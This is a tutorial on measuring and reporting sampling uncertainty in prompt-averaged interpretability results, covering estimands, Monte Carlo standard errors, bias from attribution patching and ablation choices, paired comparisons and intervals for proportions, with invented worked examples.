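# How to measure and report sampling uncertainty in interpretability results averaged over prompts

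## Interpretability results as averages over prompts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal computations. In a typical experiment on a language model, researchers run the model on a few dozen to several thousand prompts, measure something internal on each one, and report the mean, called a prompt average. A different set of prompts, drawn in the same way, would have produced a somewhat different average. Sampling uncertainty is the extent of that variation, and researchers can often estimate it from the same runs with almost no extra computation. Most of the tools come from Monte Carlo simulation, where the same problem has arisen since the 1940s.

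### From prompt to logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving normalisation aside, the residual stream at a given layer is the token's initial vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities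 for the next token. Any vector computed along the way is called an activation.

Researchers often reduce the output to a single number by taking the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. This difference equals the log-odds between them, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. A difference of 2 in favour of "Rome" over "Paris" therefore means "Rome" is about 7.4 times as probable.

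As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) states, fixing the input and the intervention also fixes the activations and the output. Randomness comes from the choice of inputs.

### Five quantities and their common form

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a simple case. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP, with the saved value, and see how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". With an ordinary run of the Colosseum prompt for comparison, the experiment takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such techniques to non-experts, counts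 them. The input x is here a pair of prompts, and the per-prompt effect is

g(x) = M(ordinary run) − M(patched run),

where M is the logit difference or some other measure of the output.

Patching needs a new forward pass for every component tested. Attribution patching avoids this with a gradient-based approximation. For each component, g(x) is the gradient of M with respect to the activation, multiplied by the difference between the activation's values on the two inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the model. Researchers then average the scores over a dataset and keep the strongest components or connections as a circuit, the subset of the model that supposedly carries out the behaviour.

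A lens translates an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary, so that a person can read it as a list of words. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does this with one matrix per layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives, and here it describes how a small change in the activation at one position would shift the final layer's residual stream at that position or a later one. For a single prompt x, g(x) is the mean of these Jacobians over pairs of positions, and the lens is the mean of g(x) over one thousand prompts from a distribution resembling the model's pretraining data. Besides reducing noise, averaging over prompts is supposed to isolate the model's general disposition to verbalise a concept, which a Jacobian from one prompt mixes with the particular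 use of that concept in that context.

A difference-of-means direction is a vector that points from the mean activation on one kind of prompt to the mean activation on another. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a common method to compute a "refusal direction". It records the last token's activation on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averages each group, subtracts one mean from the other, and rescales the result to length one. Here g(x) is the activation vector. The subtraction and rescaling happen after the averaging, so the direction is a function of two averages.

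Finally, a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires. For a document x, g(x) is the feature's firing rate within that document, and if all documents have equal length, the mean of g(x) is the overall rate. Researchers use these rates to remove features that almost never fire. Barez and colleagues mention a possible cut-off of 0.01%, or one token in ten thousand.

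All five rest on the same operation: compute g(x) on each of n prompts, then average.

ḡ = [g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)] / n

The formula is the same whether g(x) is a number, a vector or a matrix. Once the researcher has chosen a model and a method, g is an ordinary function, and repetitions of the experiment differ mainly in their prompts. Some patching methods, however, corrupt the input with random noise, which the researcher can treat as part of x and draw afresh each time. Training a sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so a second autoencoder would have somewhat different features no matter how many prompts the researcher used to measure their firing rates.

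Some interpretability tools are not averages over prompts. The logit lens, a precursor of the J-lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation and uses no sample. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer by minimising average error over a dataset. Its matrices depend on the sample, but they are found by optimisation and have no per-prompt values from which to compute an SD.

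### Estimand, estimator and error

Suppose the prompts are a random sample from a population, such as all the sentences a certain generator can produce. The estimand is the quantity the researcher wants to know, here the population mean μ of g(x). The estimator is the rule for guessing μ from the sample, here the sample average ḡ.

Bias is the difference between μ and the mean of the averages we would get by repeating the experiment many times, each time with a fresh sample of n prompts. The average over randomly drawn prompts is an unbiased estimate of the mean of the population they were drawn from. But if the claim is about English sentences in general and every prompt comes from one template, the average can be a badly biased estimate for that claim, and drawing more prompts from the template will not reduce the bias.

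The width of the scatter depends on the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the per-prompt values differ from one another. The SD belongs to the population and the model; more prompts pin it down more accurately but do not shrink it. What shrinks is the standard error, the SD of the average itself over the imagined repetitions. When the prompts are independent, their variances (squared SDs) add, so the sum of n values has variance n × SD² and the average has variance SD²/n. Taking the square root gives

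standard error = SD / √n.

The population's SD isn't known exactly, so the formula uses the sample's SD instead, which gives the Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE). This error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts, and gaining one more reliable decimal digit takes a hundred times as many.

Two theorems support the rule. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws converges to μ as n grows. By the central limit theorem, the error in that average approximately follows a bell curve for large n, with a width equal to the standard error, even when the individual values look nothing like a bell curve. The central limit theorem requires a finite SD, and n may have to be very large if a few rare prompts have enormous effects. Because of this theorem, an average and an MCSE are often enough to build a confidence interval.

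An invented example illustrates the difference between the two measures. Patching an attention head on five prompt pairs changes the logit difference by 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0.

- The average is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5.
- The deviations from it are −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares sum to 5.0. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 1.25 and an SD of about 1.12.
- The MCSE is 1.12 / √5 = 0.50.

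The SD of 1.12 measures how much the head's effect varies between prompt pairs, so the effect on one pair could easily be 1.4 or 3.6. The MCSE of 0.50 measures the uncertainty in the estimated mean effect, which is about half a unit. With more pairs of the same kind, the SD would stay near 1.12, but the MCSE would fall to 0.25 with twenty pairs and 0.05 with five hundred. If a paper reports "2.5 ± 1.1" without naming the measure, readers can't tell whether 1.1 is the SD or the MCSE. Five values are also too few to estimate the SD reliably. For bell-shaped data, the estimate would typically be off by about a third.

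### What Monte Carlo estimation is

Monte Carlo estimation approximates an expected value by averaging over random draws. Stanisław Ulam and John von Neumann developed it at Los Alamos in the late 1940s for problems such as the movement of neutrons through fissile material, where the equations were intractable but a computer could simulate neutrons one at a time. Its users needed error estimates from the start. Runs with different random numbers give different answers, and without a standard error users can't tell which digits are reliable. Each draw also takes computing time, so users have to decide when the estimate is precise enough to stop.

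In many problems in physics and statistics, there is also no practical way to draw independently from the distribution of interest. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead produces each draw by randomly modifying the previous one, following rules that make the chain visit every region in the right proportion in the long run. Neighbouring draws therefore resemble each other, so ten thousand of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. The early draws also reflect the arbitrary starting point, and a chain can stay in one region and look stable while missing another. Because of these problems, statisticians developed the effective sample size (ESS), which is the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error, and R-hat, which compares several separately started chains to check whether their results are similar.

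A prompt average is a Monte Carlo estimate whenever the prompts are random draws from the population of interest. It is hardly ever an MCMC estimate, because prompts sampled from a corpus do not depend on a starting point and their order does not matter. They may still be dependent if they are grouped, as when forty prompts share a template or a hundred passages come from the same book. Effective sample size is therefore still a useful idea, but there is no reason to discard the early draws. MCMC users have the better practice of writing down the target distribution before they begin. Interpretability researchers frequently start from a list of prompts that somebody wrote or generated, and leave the reader to guess which population it represents.

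### The statistical view in interpretability

Work on smaller models for tabular data was the first to treat an explanation of a model as an estimate with an error bar. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, studied Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. The method measures a feature's contribution by simulating its absence, usually by substituting values from other "reference" inputs. Merrick and Taly proved that, for a broad class of these methods, the attribution equals the mean of the attributions computed against each reference separately. The attribution is therefore an average of g(x), with references in place of prompts, and its standard error can be computed without further Shapley calculations.

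In their worked example, a model predicts bike rentals. With 100 random references, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10 for one prediction, and the working-day indicator had 8. The 95% confidence intervals were −36 to 15 and −1 to 12, so the sign of each attribution was uncertain. With the full test set, the intervals shrank to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day, so the −10 probably had the wrong sign. The hour's interval narrowed tenfold, as the square-root rule predicts for about a hundred times as many references. At the time, the official code for KernelSHAP, a popular Shapley method, displayed a warning to users who supplied more than 100 references.

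The same example shows that the mean alone can mislead. The hour's average attribution was tiny because positive and negative values cancelled, yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, in absolute value, against more than 60% of the references. A reader could see a correct, narrow confidence interval around a mean near zero and wrongly conclude that the hour was irrelevant.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) gave this point as general advice in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They observed that many interpretation methods are defined in terms of expected values but use Monte Carlo approximations and report only the mean. Their example was a feature that had no true effect on the outcome. Plots of its apparent effect differed when they recomputed them for one fitted model on ten different samples of 100 data points,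 and also when they refitted the model on ten new datasets. Only the first comparison measures sampling uncertainty about a fixed model. The second matters when the conclusion is about the world that generated the data, or about models of this type in general, and most work on a particular language model makes no such claim.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability were slower to adopt statistical language. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) cautioned that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used, which concerns the estimand, but they gave no advice on error bars. Méloux and co-authors argued in 2025 that circuits should come with uncertainty estimates, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) built on that paper to give the full formulation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a component's score on one pair of ordinary and corrupted inputs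 as a random variable. The estimand is the expected score over the joint distribution of such pairs, and the estimator is the mean score over a finite dataset. A selection rule then uses the estimated scores to choose a circuit, so errors in the scores carry over to the circuit and can be magnified. They describe these concepts as standard but rarely applied in the field, and in their own experiments they found circuits that changed considerably when they resampled the data.

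*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "variance" for a circuit. Resampling variance is the change caused by drawing a new batch from the same distribution, and it corresponds to the standard error. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's score varies from one input to the next, which is the SD. Rephrasing variance is the change caused by rewording the prompts. Wu and colleagues find that different templates tend to activate different circuits, so rephrasing variance looks more like a change of estimand than like noise. Asiaee (2026) broadens the estimand to an average over a stated distribution of interventions as well as inputs, and adapts confidence intervals for researchers who look at their results while the experiment is still running.

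## Deciding what the average is supposed to estimate

The MCSE estimates how much the average would vary across other sets of prompts the researcher might have drawn, so it is meaningful only once the researcher has specified where those prompts would come from. Suppose patching one attention head on 500 prompts changes the logit difference by 0.80 on average, with an SD of 1.0. The usual formula gives an MCSE of 0.045, which may be about right, too large or far too small, depending on which prompts the claim is about. The researcher cannot tell which from the 500 measurements alone.

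The much-studied indirect object identification (IOI) task shows the problem. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the standard dataset as 15 sentence templates, which a program fills with names in one of two orders. If A is the correct answer and B is the other name, the example above has the order BABA, and swapping the first two names would make it ABBA.

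### Three targets for the same 500 prompts

The narrowest target is the mean effect on exactly these 500 prompts. The estimate of 0.80 then has no sampling error, because the researcher has measured the whole population and a rerun would give the same value. This target is enough to show that an effect exists somewhere or to compare two methods on a fixed benchmark.

A wider target is every prompt the generator can produce. With 20 names there are 380 ordered pairs, so 15 templates and two orders give 11,400 prompts. The population is finite, and the sample has already revealed part of it. For a random sample of n prompts out of N, drawn without repeats, the standard error shrinks by a factor called the finite-population correction:

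MCSE = (SD / √n) × √(1 − n/N).

The correction factor is 0.98 for a sample of 500 of the 11,400 prompts, so it barely changes the standard error. It is 0.71 for half the prompts and zero for all of them. If a script picks names independently for each prompt, it can produce the same prompt twice, and the ordinary formula applies without the correction.

The widest target is all natural ways of posing the task, including dialogue, passive sentences and stories in which the names are far apart. Running all 11,400 prompts would remove the sampling error for the generator, but the researcher would still have seen only 15 phrasings. If the effect varies a lot between templates, the number of independent observations is closer to 15 than to 500, and the MCSE of 0.045 is much too small. Somebody also wrote the 15 templates, because no list of all natural phrasings exists to draw from at random, so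 any error bar for this target assumes that they resemble a random sample.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark published "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experimenter studying whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs might show twenty nouns and twenty verbs to fifty people, then test whether the difference is consistent across people. This test treats people as a random effect, a sample from a larger population, and words as a fixed effect, the only words of interest. But the conclusion is about nouns and verbs in general. If these twenty nouns are unusually familiar, almost everyone will recognise them faster. Testing more people will then make the result look more certain without making it any more likely to hold for other nouns.

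Clark's remedy was to test the difference both across people (a statistic called F₁) and across words (F₂), and to combine the two:

minF′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

The combined value is always smaller than either part, so it is less likely to reach significance. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used Monte Carlo simulation to check how often such tests give a significant result when there is no effect. In extreme cases, F₁ and F₂ did so at least ten times as often as intended, which would be at least half the time at the usual 5% level. The combined statistic, however, was very conservative when the words differed little from one another or when the effect differed little between people.

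Yarkoni extends the argument beyond words in *The generalizability crisis*. He observes that psychologists routinely treat people as a sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. He asks researchers to make sure that their verbal claims and statistical models refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations.

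In interpretability the model takes the place of the participant, and there is usually only one, so an analysis across prompts is the right kind for a claim about that model. The fallacy recurs when many prompts share a few templates, because filling the same 15 templates with more names is like showing the same twenty nouns to more people. A claim about language models in general would need a sample of models as well as prompts. Brain-imaging research has the same structure, with many people viewing the same pictures, and *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends one statistical model with random effects for people and pictures. Separate analyses by person and by picture do not keep false positives at the stated rate.

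A narrow target is legitimate as long as the paper states it. A researcher may want to reverse-engineer one behaviour on a few templates because a more varied set would mix several mechanisms. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* proposes that every empirical article identify and justify its target population in the discussion section, since readers otherwise assume the broadest possible one. In interpretability, a narrow target also has a statistical advantage. A computer can sample prompts at random from a generator, so the standard error rests on actual random sampling rather than an assumption about the templates. But a title that claims a result about English would overstate what such a study shows.

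### Errors that more prompts do not remove

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from the draw. Other errors affect every sample in much the same way.

The simplest error is to use a dataset that doesn't match the intended population. Suppose a head's mean effect is 1.2 on BABA prompts and 0.4 on ABBA prompts. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the average converges to 0.8 as the dataset grows. But if only one in five sentences in the intended population has the BABA order, the correct mean is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.56. Reweighting the two groups would fix this error, but it can't account for phrasings that are missing from the data.

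Attribution patching adds an error of its own, because it extends the slope at the original activation in a straight line to the replacement, while the network's actual response curves. To second order, the error is

½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the approximation with exact patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the mean absolute error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ran from 7% to 69%. These errors would matter less if they cancelled across prompts, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign.

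The approximation can also miss a component entirely. When a head's attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all its weight is on one token, the gradient can be close to zero even though a full replacement would change the output a lot. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, correct for this. They also run exact patching on random subsets of the low-scoring components to bound the effects that the gradient could still have missed.

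Integrated gradients, another approximation, averages gradients taken at several steps between the original activation and its replacement. With enough steps, this should reproduce the exact effect of patching one component. With ten steps, Zhang and Wang found errors of 3% to 64% across nine model–task pairs. Adding prompts does not correct the error from using too few steps, and adding steps may not be enough either. For the IOI task on Pythia-410M, a small open model, they report an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% in a separate comparison with about forty. Unless the two comparisons differ in some other way, something besides the number of steps is contributing to the error.

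The choice of replacement matters more. Ablating a component means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. Researchers replace the activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this can harm the model's performance. Deletion removes information the model needed, while "spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that later layers respond as if to a different prompt or to one unlike anything in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that damages the model's output least. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's effect under this optimal ablation was 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation, 17.7% under resample ablation and 33.0% under mean ablation. Optimal ablation can't give a larger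 effect than the other three by construction, but the size of the gap is an empirical finding. A researcher who treats the zero-ablation effect as a component's "importance" could therefore overstate it by a factor of nine, even with no sampling error.

Miller and colleagues doubt that one ablation is correct for every purpose, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a short program. The model uses one of its connections only for information about token positions. Those positions are the same for every prompt, so resampling the connection from another prompt leaves the output unchanged, while setting it to zero destroys information the model uses. The connection's effect is exactly zero under resampling and substantial under zero ablation, however many prompts the researcher runs. Whether this discrepancy counts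 as bias depends on the claim. If a paper defines its estimand as the effect of zero ablation, zero ablation measures it without bias. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

Mean ablation has another problem, because the replacement mean is itself an average over reference prompts. Miller and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the published IOI circuit, which is the share of the model's logit difference that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness rose steadily as they enlarged the reference set. So the score is low on average when the reference set is small, and testing the circuit on more prompts would not correct that.

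### Bias squared plus variance

Mean squared error combines both kinds of error. If θ is the estimand and ḡ the average,

mean squared error = (mean of ḡ − θ)² + variance of ḡ = bias² + SD²/n,

where the last step assumes independent prompts. More prompts shrink only the second term. In an invented case, the true mean effect of a component is 0.50, attribution patching gives 0.40 on average, and the SD is 1.0. The intervals below are centred on 0.40, where a typical sample would put them.

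| Prompts | MCSE | Typical 95% interval | Root mean squared error | Share of intervals containing 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.79 | 0.22 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The estimate improves with every row, but the interval becomes more misleading. At 25 prompts the interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true value despite the bias, but at 2,500 it almost never does. The root mean squared error can't fall below 0.10, so if exact patching has the same SD, a hundred exact measurements would be as accurate as any number of approximate ones.

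Researchers can also combine the two methods by approximating effects on many prompts, measuring them exactly on a few, and adding the average difference (exact minus approximate) to the approximate mean. On a factual-completion task, Zhang and colleagues cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% this way. Averaging the exact measurements alone gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the combination, partly because there were few of them. A correction helps only if it moves the estimate toward the true value, and by less than twice the bias. On IOI in one model, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because on each prompt they had chosen components with large approximate scores for exact measurement. A component's differences therefore came from prompts on which its score was high.

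### When the mean is a poor target

An average can be unbiased and precise but still of little use. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the mean effect is zero, and with 400 prompts its MCSE is only 0.1. The mean absolute effect is 2, and the share of prompts with a positive effect is 50%. These are different estimands from the mean, as are medians and trimmed averages. Absolute effects cannot cancel, but averaging them also makes random variation look like an effect, for instance when the counterfactual prompt is drawn at random.

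An average can mislead even when the effect doesn't change sign between subpopulations. The informal post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes the general case, in which a dataset combines prompts on which an intervention has the predicted effect with prompts on which it has none. The combined mean still moves in the predicted direction, so the usual analysis supports the hypothesis for the whole dataset, although it is false for the prompts with no effect.

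The author had seen this twice. In work on IOI, a sparse-autoencoder feature appeared important across the full dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. The second case involved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as the steering grew stronger, but the effect on individual questions was quite different, and on a significant fraction of them steering had the opposite effect.

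The author recommends reporting the variance across prompts alongside the mean. Researchers who have reason to suspect a particular factor, such as name order, can also compute how much of the variance it explains. One commenter found the weakness unsurprising, saying that any method that summarises a model's behaviour on a selected dataset has it, and that work on Shapley values and other explanation methods had documented it for years. Another asked whether this meant the circuit's causal role was spurious, and whether a good measure should require an increase on individual examples as well as on average. The author guessed that spurious factors had not unduly influenced the circuit, but had not tested this rigorously.

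The author also conceded that both recommendations have limits. A high variance doesn't show what caused it. Trying one split after another until something explains the variance, or removing prompts until the variance is small, is p-hacking (searching through analyses for a favourable result), so it is better to choose the groups in advance. Name order is an obvious candidate for IOI, since Miller and colleagues also found systematically higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. They concluded that the published circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts.

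Even "the average" can be ambiguous when the result is a percentage. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. The IOI circuit's published faithfulness of 87% is a ratio of means, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher values by averaging the percentages. On some prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. More data would not make the two figures agree, because they estimate different things.

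### What to write down before computing anything

Four choices determine the estimand. A researcher who makes them after seeing the results can pick whichever population or aggregate gives the most favorable result. For the invented IOI study, the choices might be as follows.

- Population: all 11,400 prompts the generator can produce, with equal weight. Prompts that the model answers wrongly stay in, since dropping them would change the population.
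- Sampling unit: one prompt, drawn at random without repeats. For a claim about other phrasings the unit would be the template, and the study would need many more than 15.
- Aggregate: the mean change in logit difference, reported for ABBA and BABA prompts separately as well as together.
- Held fixed: the model, the head and token position, exact patching and not a gradient approximation, and the rule for choosing the replacement activation. If that rule picks a random counterfactual prompt, the counterfactual itself is part of the draw.

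## Computing an error bar for a single score

After making these choices, the researcher can compute the error bar in a few lines of code. In the simplest case, each prompt gives one number and the prompts are drawn independently, with no shared templates or source documents.

### From 200 prompts to an interval

Suppose a researcher patches one attention head on 200 independently drawn prompts and records the change in logit difference on each. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

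1. Save all 200 values, each with an identifier for its prompt.
2. Average them. The mean is 0.42.
3. Compute the SD, again dividing by n − 1, which is now 199. The SD is 1.1.
4. Divide the SD by √n. The MCSE is 1.1 / √200 = 0.078.
5. Go 1.96 MCSEs to either side of the mean. The 95% interval is 0.42 ± 0.15, or about 0.27 to 0.57.

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 SDs of its centre. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh samples of 200 prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the population mean. Individual effects vary far more, and if they are bell-shaped, about a third of them are negative.

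The first step is the easiest to skip and the hardest to fix later, because an SD can't be calculated from a mean alone. The saved per-prompt values also let researchers compare components prompt by prompt or resample. For the same reason, *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes error bars for language-model benchmarks, takes a table of per-item scores as input rather than a pair of averages.

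With few prompts, the SD is a rough estimate, and a multiplier of 1.96 makes the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution gives a larger multiplier: 1.97 for 200 prompts, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. For the five prompt pairs in the first section, with a mean of 2.5 and an MCSE of 0.50, this widens the interval from 1.5–3.5 to 1.1–3.9. NumPy's standard-deviation function divides by n unless the user specifies n − 1, which hardly matters at 200 prompts but makes the SD 11% too small at five.

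Readers also need to know what an error bar on a plot represents. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steers and patches activations to find where a model represents its confidence in an answer. The error bars on its steering results show one standard error, computed from 200 trials. Such bars cover the true mean only about 68% of the time, so a reader who wants a 95% interval has to double them.

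### How many prompts a chosen precision takes

The same formula, run backwards, gives the sample size. If h is the half-width the researcher wants, then

h = 1.96 × SD / √n, so n = (1.96 × SD / h)².

With an SD of 1.1, a half-width of 0.05 requires n = (1.96 × 1.1 / 0.05)², or about 1,860 prompts. A half-width of 0.10 requires about 465.

The formula requires an SD before the experiment has produced one. Researchers usually estimate it from a pilot run on a few dozen prompts from the same population, but this estimate has its own sampling error. For bell-shaped data, its relative standard error is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 16% for a pilot of 20. The required sample size depends on the square of the SD, so its relative error is roughly twice as large. If 20 pilot prompts give an SD of 1.1, a 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.84 to 1.61, and the corresponding sample sizes run from about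 1,080 to 3,970. A pilot of 200 narrows the range of sample sizes to between 1,540 and 2,290, and a cautious researcher plans for the upper end of the range.

Rare, large effects make the SD from a small pilot even less reliable. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 10 on one prompt in a hundred, and by small amounts centred on zero, with an SD of 0.5, on the rest. The true SD is 1.1, but a pilot of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of missing all the rare prompts. A pilot that misses them would give an SD near 0.5 and suggest about a fifth of the prompts the study needs. Researchers can't detect this problem from those 20 values alone, but their knowledge of the task might reveal it.

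If a score always lies between 0 and 1, the researcher can choose the number of prompts without a pilot. Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee uses for planning, guarantees a half-width of h with 95% confidence whenever n is at least ln(40) / (2h²), whatever the distribution of the scores. For h = 0.05, that is 738 prompts. The ordinary formula gives only 385, even with an SD of 0.5, the largest such a score can have. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to raw logit differences, because they have no fixed bounds.

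### How many digits to print

Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, propose a test for whether readers can trust a reported digit. For example, an estimate of 0.02 has one significant figure, which is reliable only if the whole confidence interval lies between 0.015 and 0.025. Otherwise the true value might round to 0.01 or 0.03.

The patching result of 0.42 fails this test. With 200 prompts, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.57, so even the first digit is uncertain. Printing "0.4" would require an interval that fits between 0.35 and 0.45, which takes about 5,200 prompts. Printing "0.42" would require one that fits between 0.415 and 0.425, which takes about 186,000.

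If applied strictly, the rule would leave many prompt averages with no digits at all, but Flegal and colleagues are more flexible in practice. In a test problem whose true answer was 2, a simulation gave 2.003 with an MCSE of 0.055. They were comfortable reporting 2.0, although the interval of roughly 1.89 to 2.11 is too wide to justify the second digit. The same simulation from a bad starting point gave 13.06 with an MCSE of 11.01, and they trusted none of those digits. They do not require every result to follow the rule, but they firmly recommend reporting the MCSE, because a reader who sees only 13.06 cannot tell that it is worthless.

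A workable convention is to round the MCSE to one or two significant figures and the estimate to the same decimal place. The patching result then becomes 0.42 (MCSE 0.08, n = 200). Printing 0.4183 would suggest precision the experiment lacks, while rounding to 0.4 would add an error of 0.02 for no benefit.

### Comparing two components on the same prompts

Suppose the researcher patches a second head on the same 200 prompts and finds a mean effect of 0.30, also with an SD of 1.1. Because both means come from the same prompts, their errors may be correlated, and a comparison of the two heads should account for that. Combining the two MCSEs as if they came from separate experiments ignores the correlation. It gives the difference of 0.12 a standard error of √(0.078² + 0.078²) = 0.11 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.34.

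That calculation is wrong here, because both heads saw the same prompts. The correct procedure is to subtract one effect from the other on each prompt and apply the five steps to the 200 differences. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the differences have an SD of

1.1 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.70,

which gives an MCSE of 0.049 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.22. The prompts on which both heads have large effects no longer add noise to the comparison. Pairing can also widen the interval. If one head tends to do more when the other does less, with a correlation of −0.5, the MCSE of the difference rises to 0.135, and the formula for separate experiments gives false confidence.

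Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for comparing models on a benchmark, and asks papers to print the correlation between the two sets of scores. A reader can then compute the paired error from the two separate ones:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

Miller's sample-size formula also covers a point that the half-width formula misses. If the true difference is exactly as large as the half-width, the interval excludes zero only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, the researcher needs

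n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²,

where the SD is that of the paired differences. For a difference of 0.12 this gives 264 prompts. Separate samples for the two heads would need about 1,320 prompts each.

The type of interval can also determine whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. Asiaee compared two ways of shrinking a small image classifier on the same inputs and interventions, and estimated a difference of 0.033 between them. An interval based only on the range of possible scores had a half-width of 0.067, so the sign of the difference was uncertain. An interval that adapts to the observed variance had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded zero.

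### Shares of prompts

Some results are yes-or-no on each prompt, such as whether patching flips the model's answer. If the result is yes on a share p of the n prompts, the SD is √(p(1 − p)) and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual interval is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For example, if patching flips none of 50 answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though patching might flip answers on other prompts.

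Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmark results with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for small samples. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well.

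The Wilson interval contains every rate p that the data do not contradict, meaning every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of it. The only change from the usual formula is that the standard error comes from the candidate rate and not from the observed share, so it does not vanish when the count is zero. Solving for p, with p̂ as the observed share and z = 1.96, gives

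[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. SciPy's `binomtest` function computes both intervals.

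| Flipped answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
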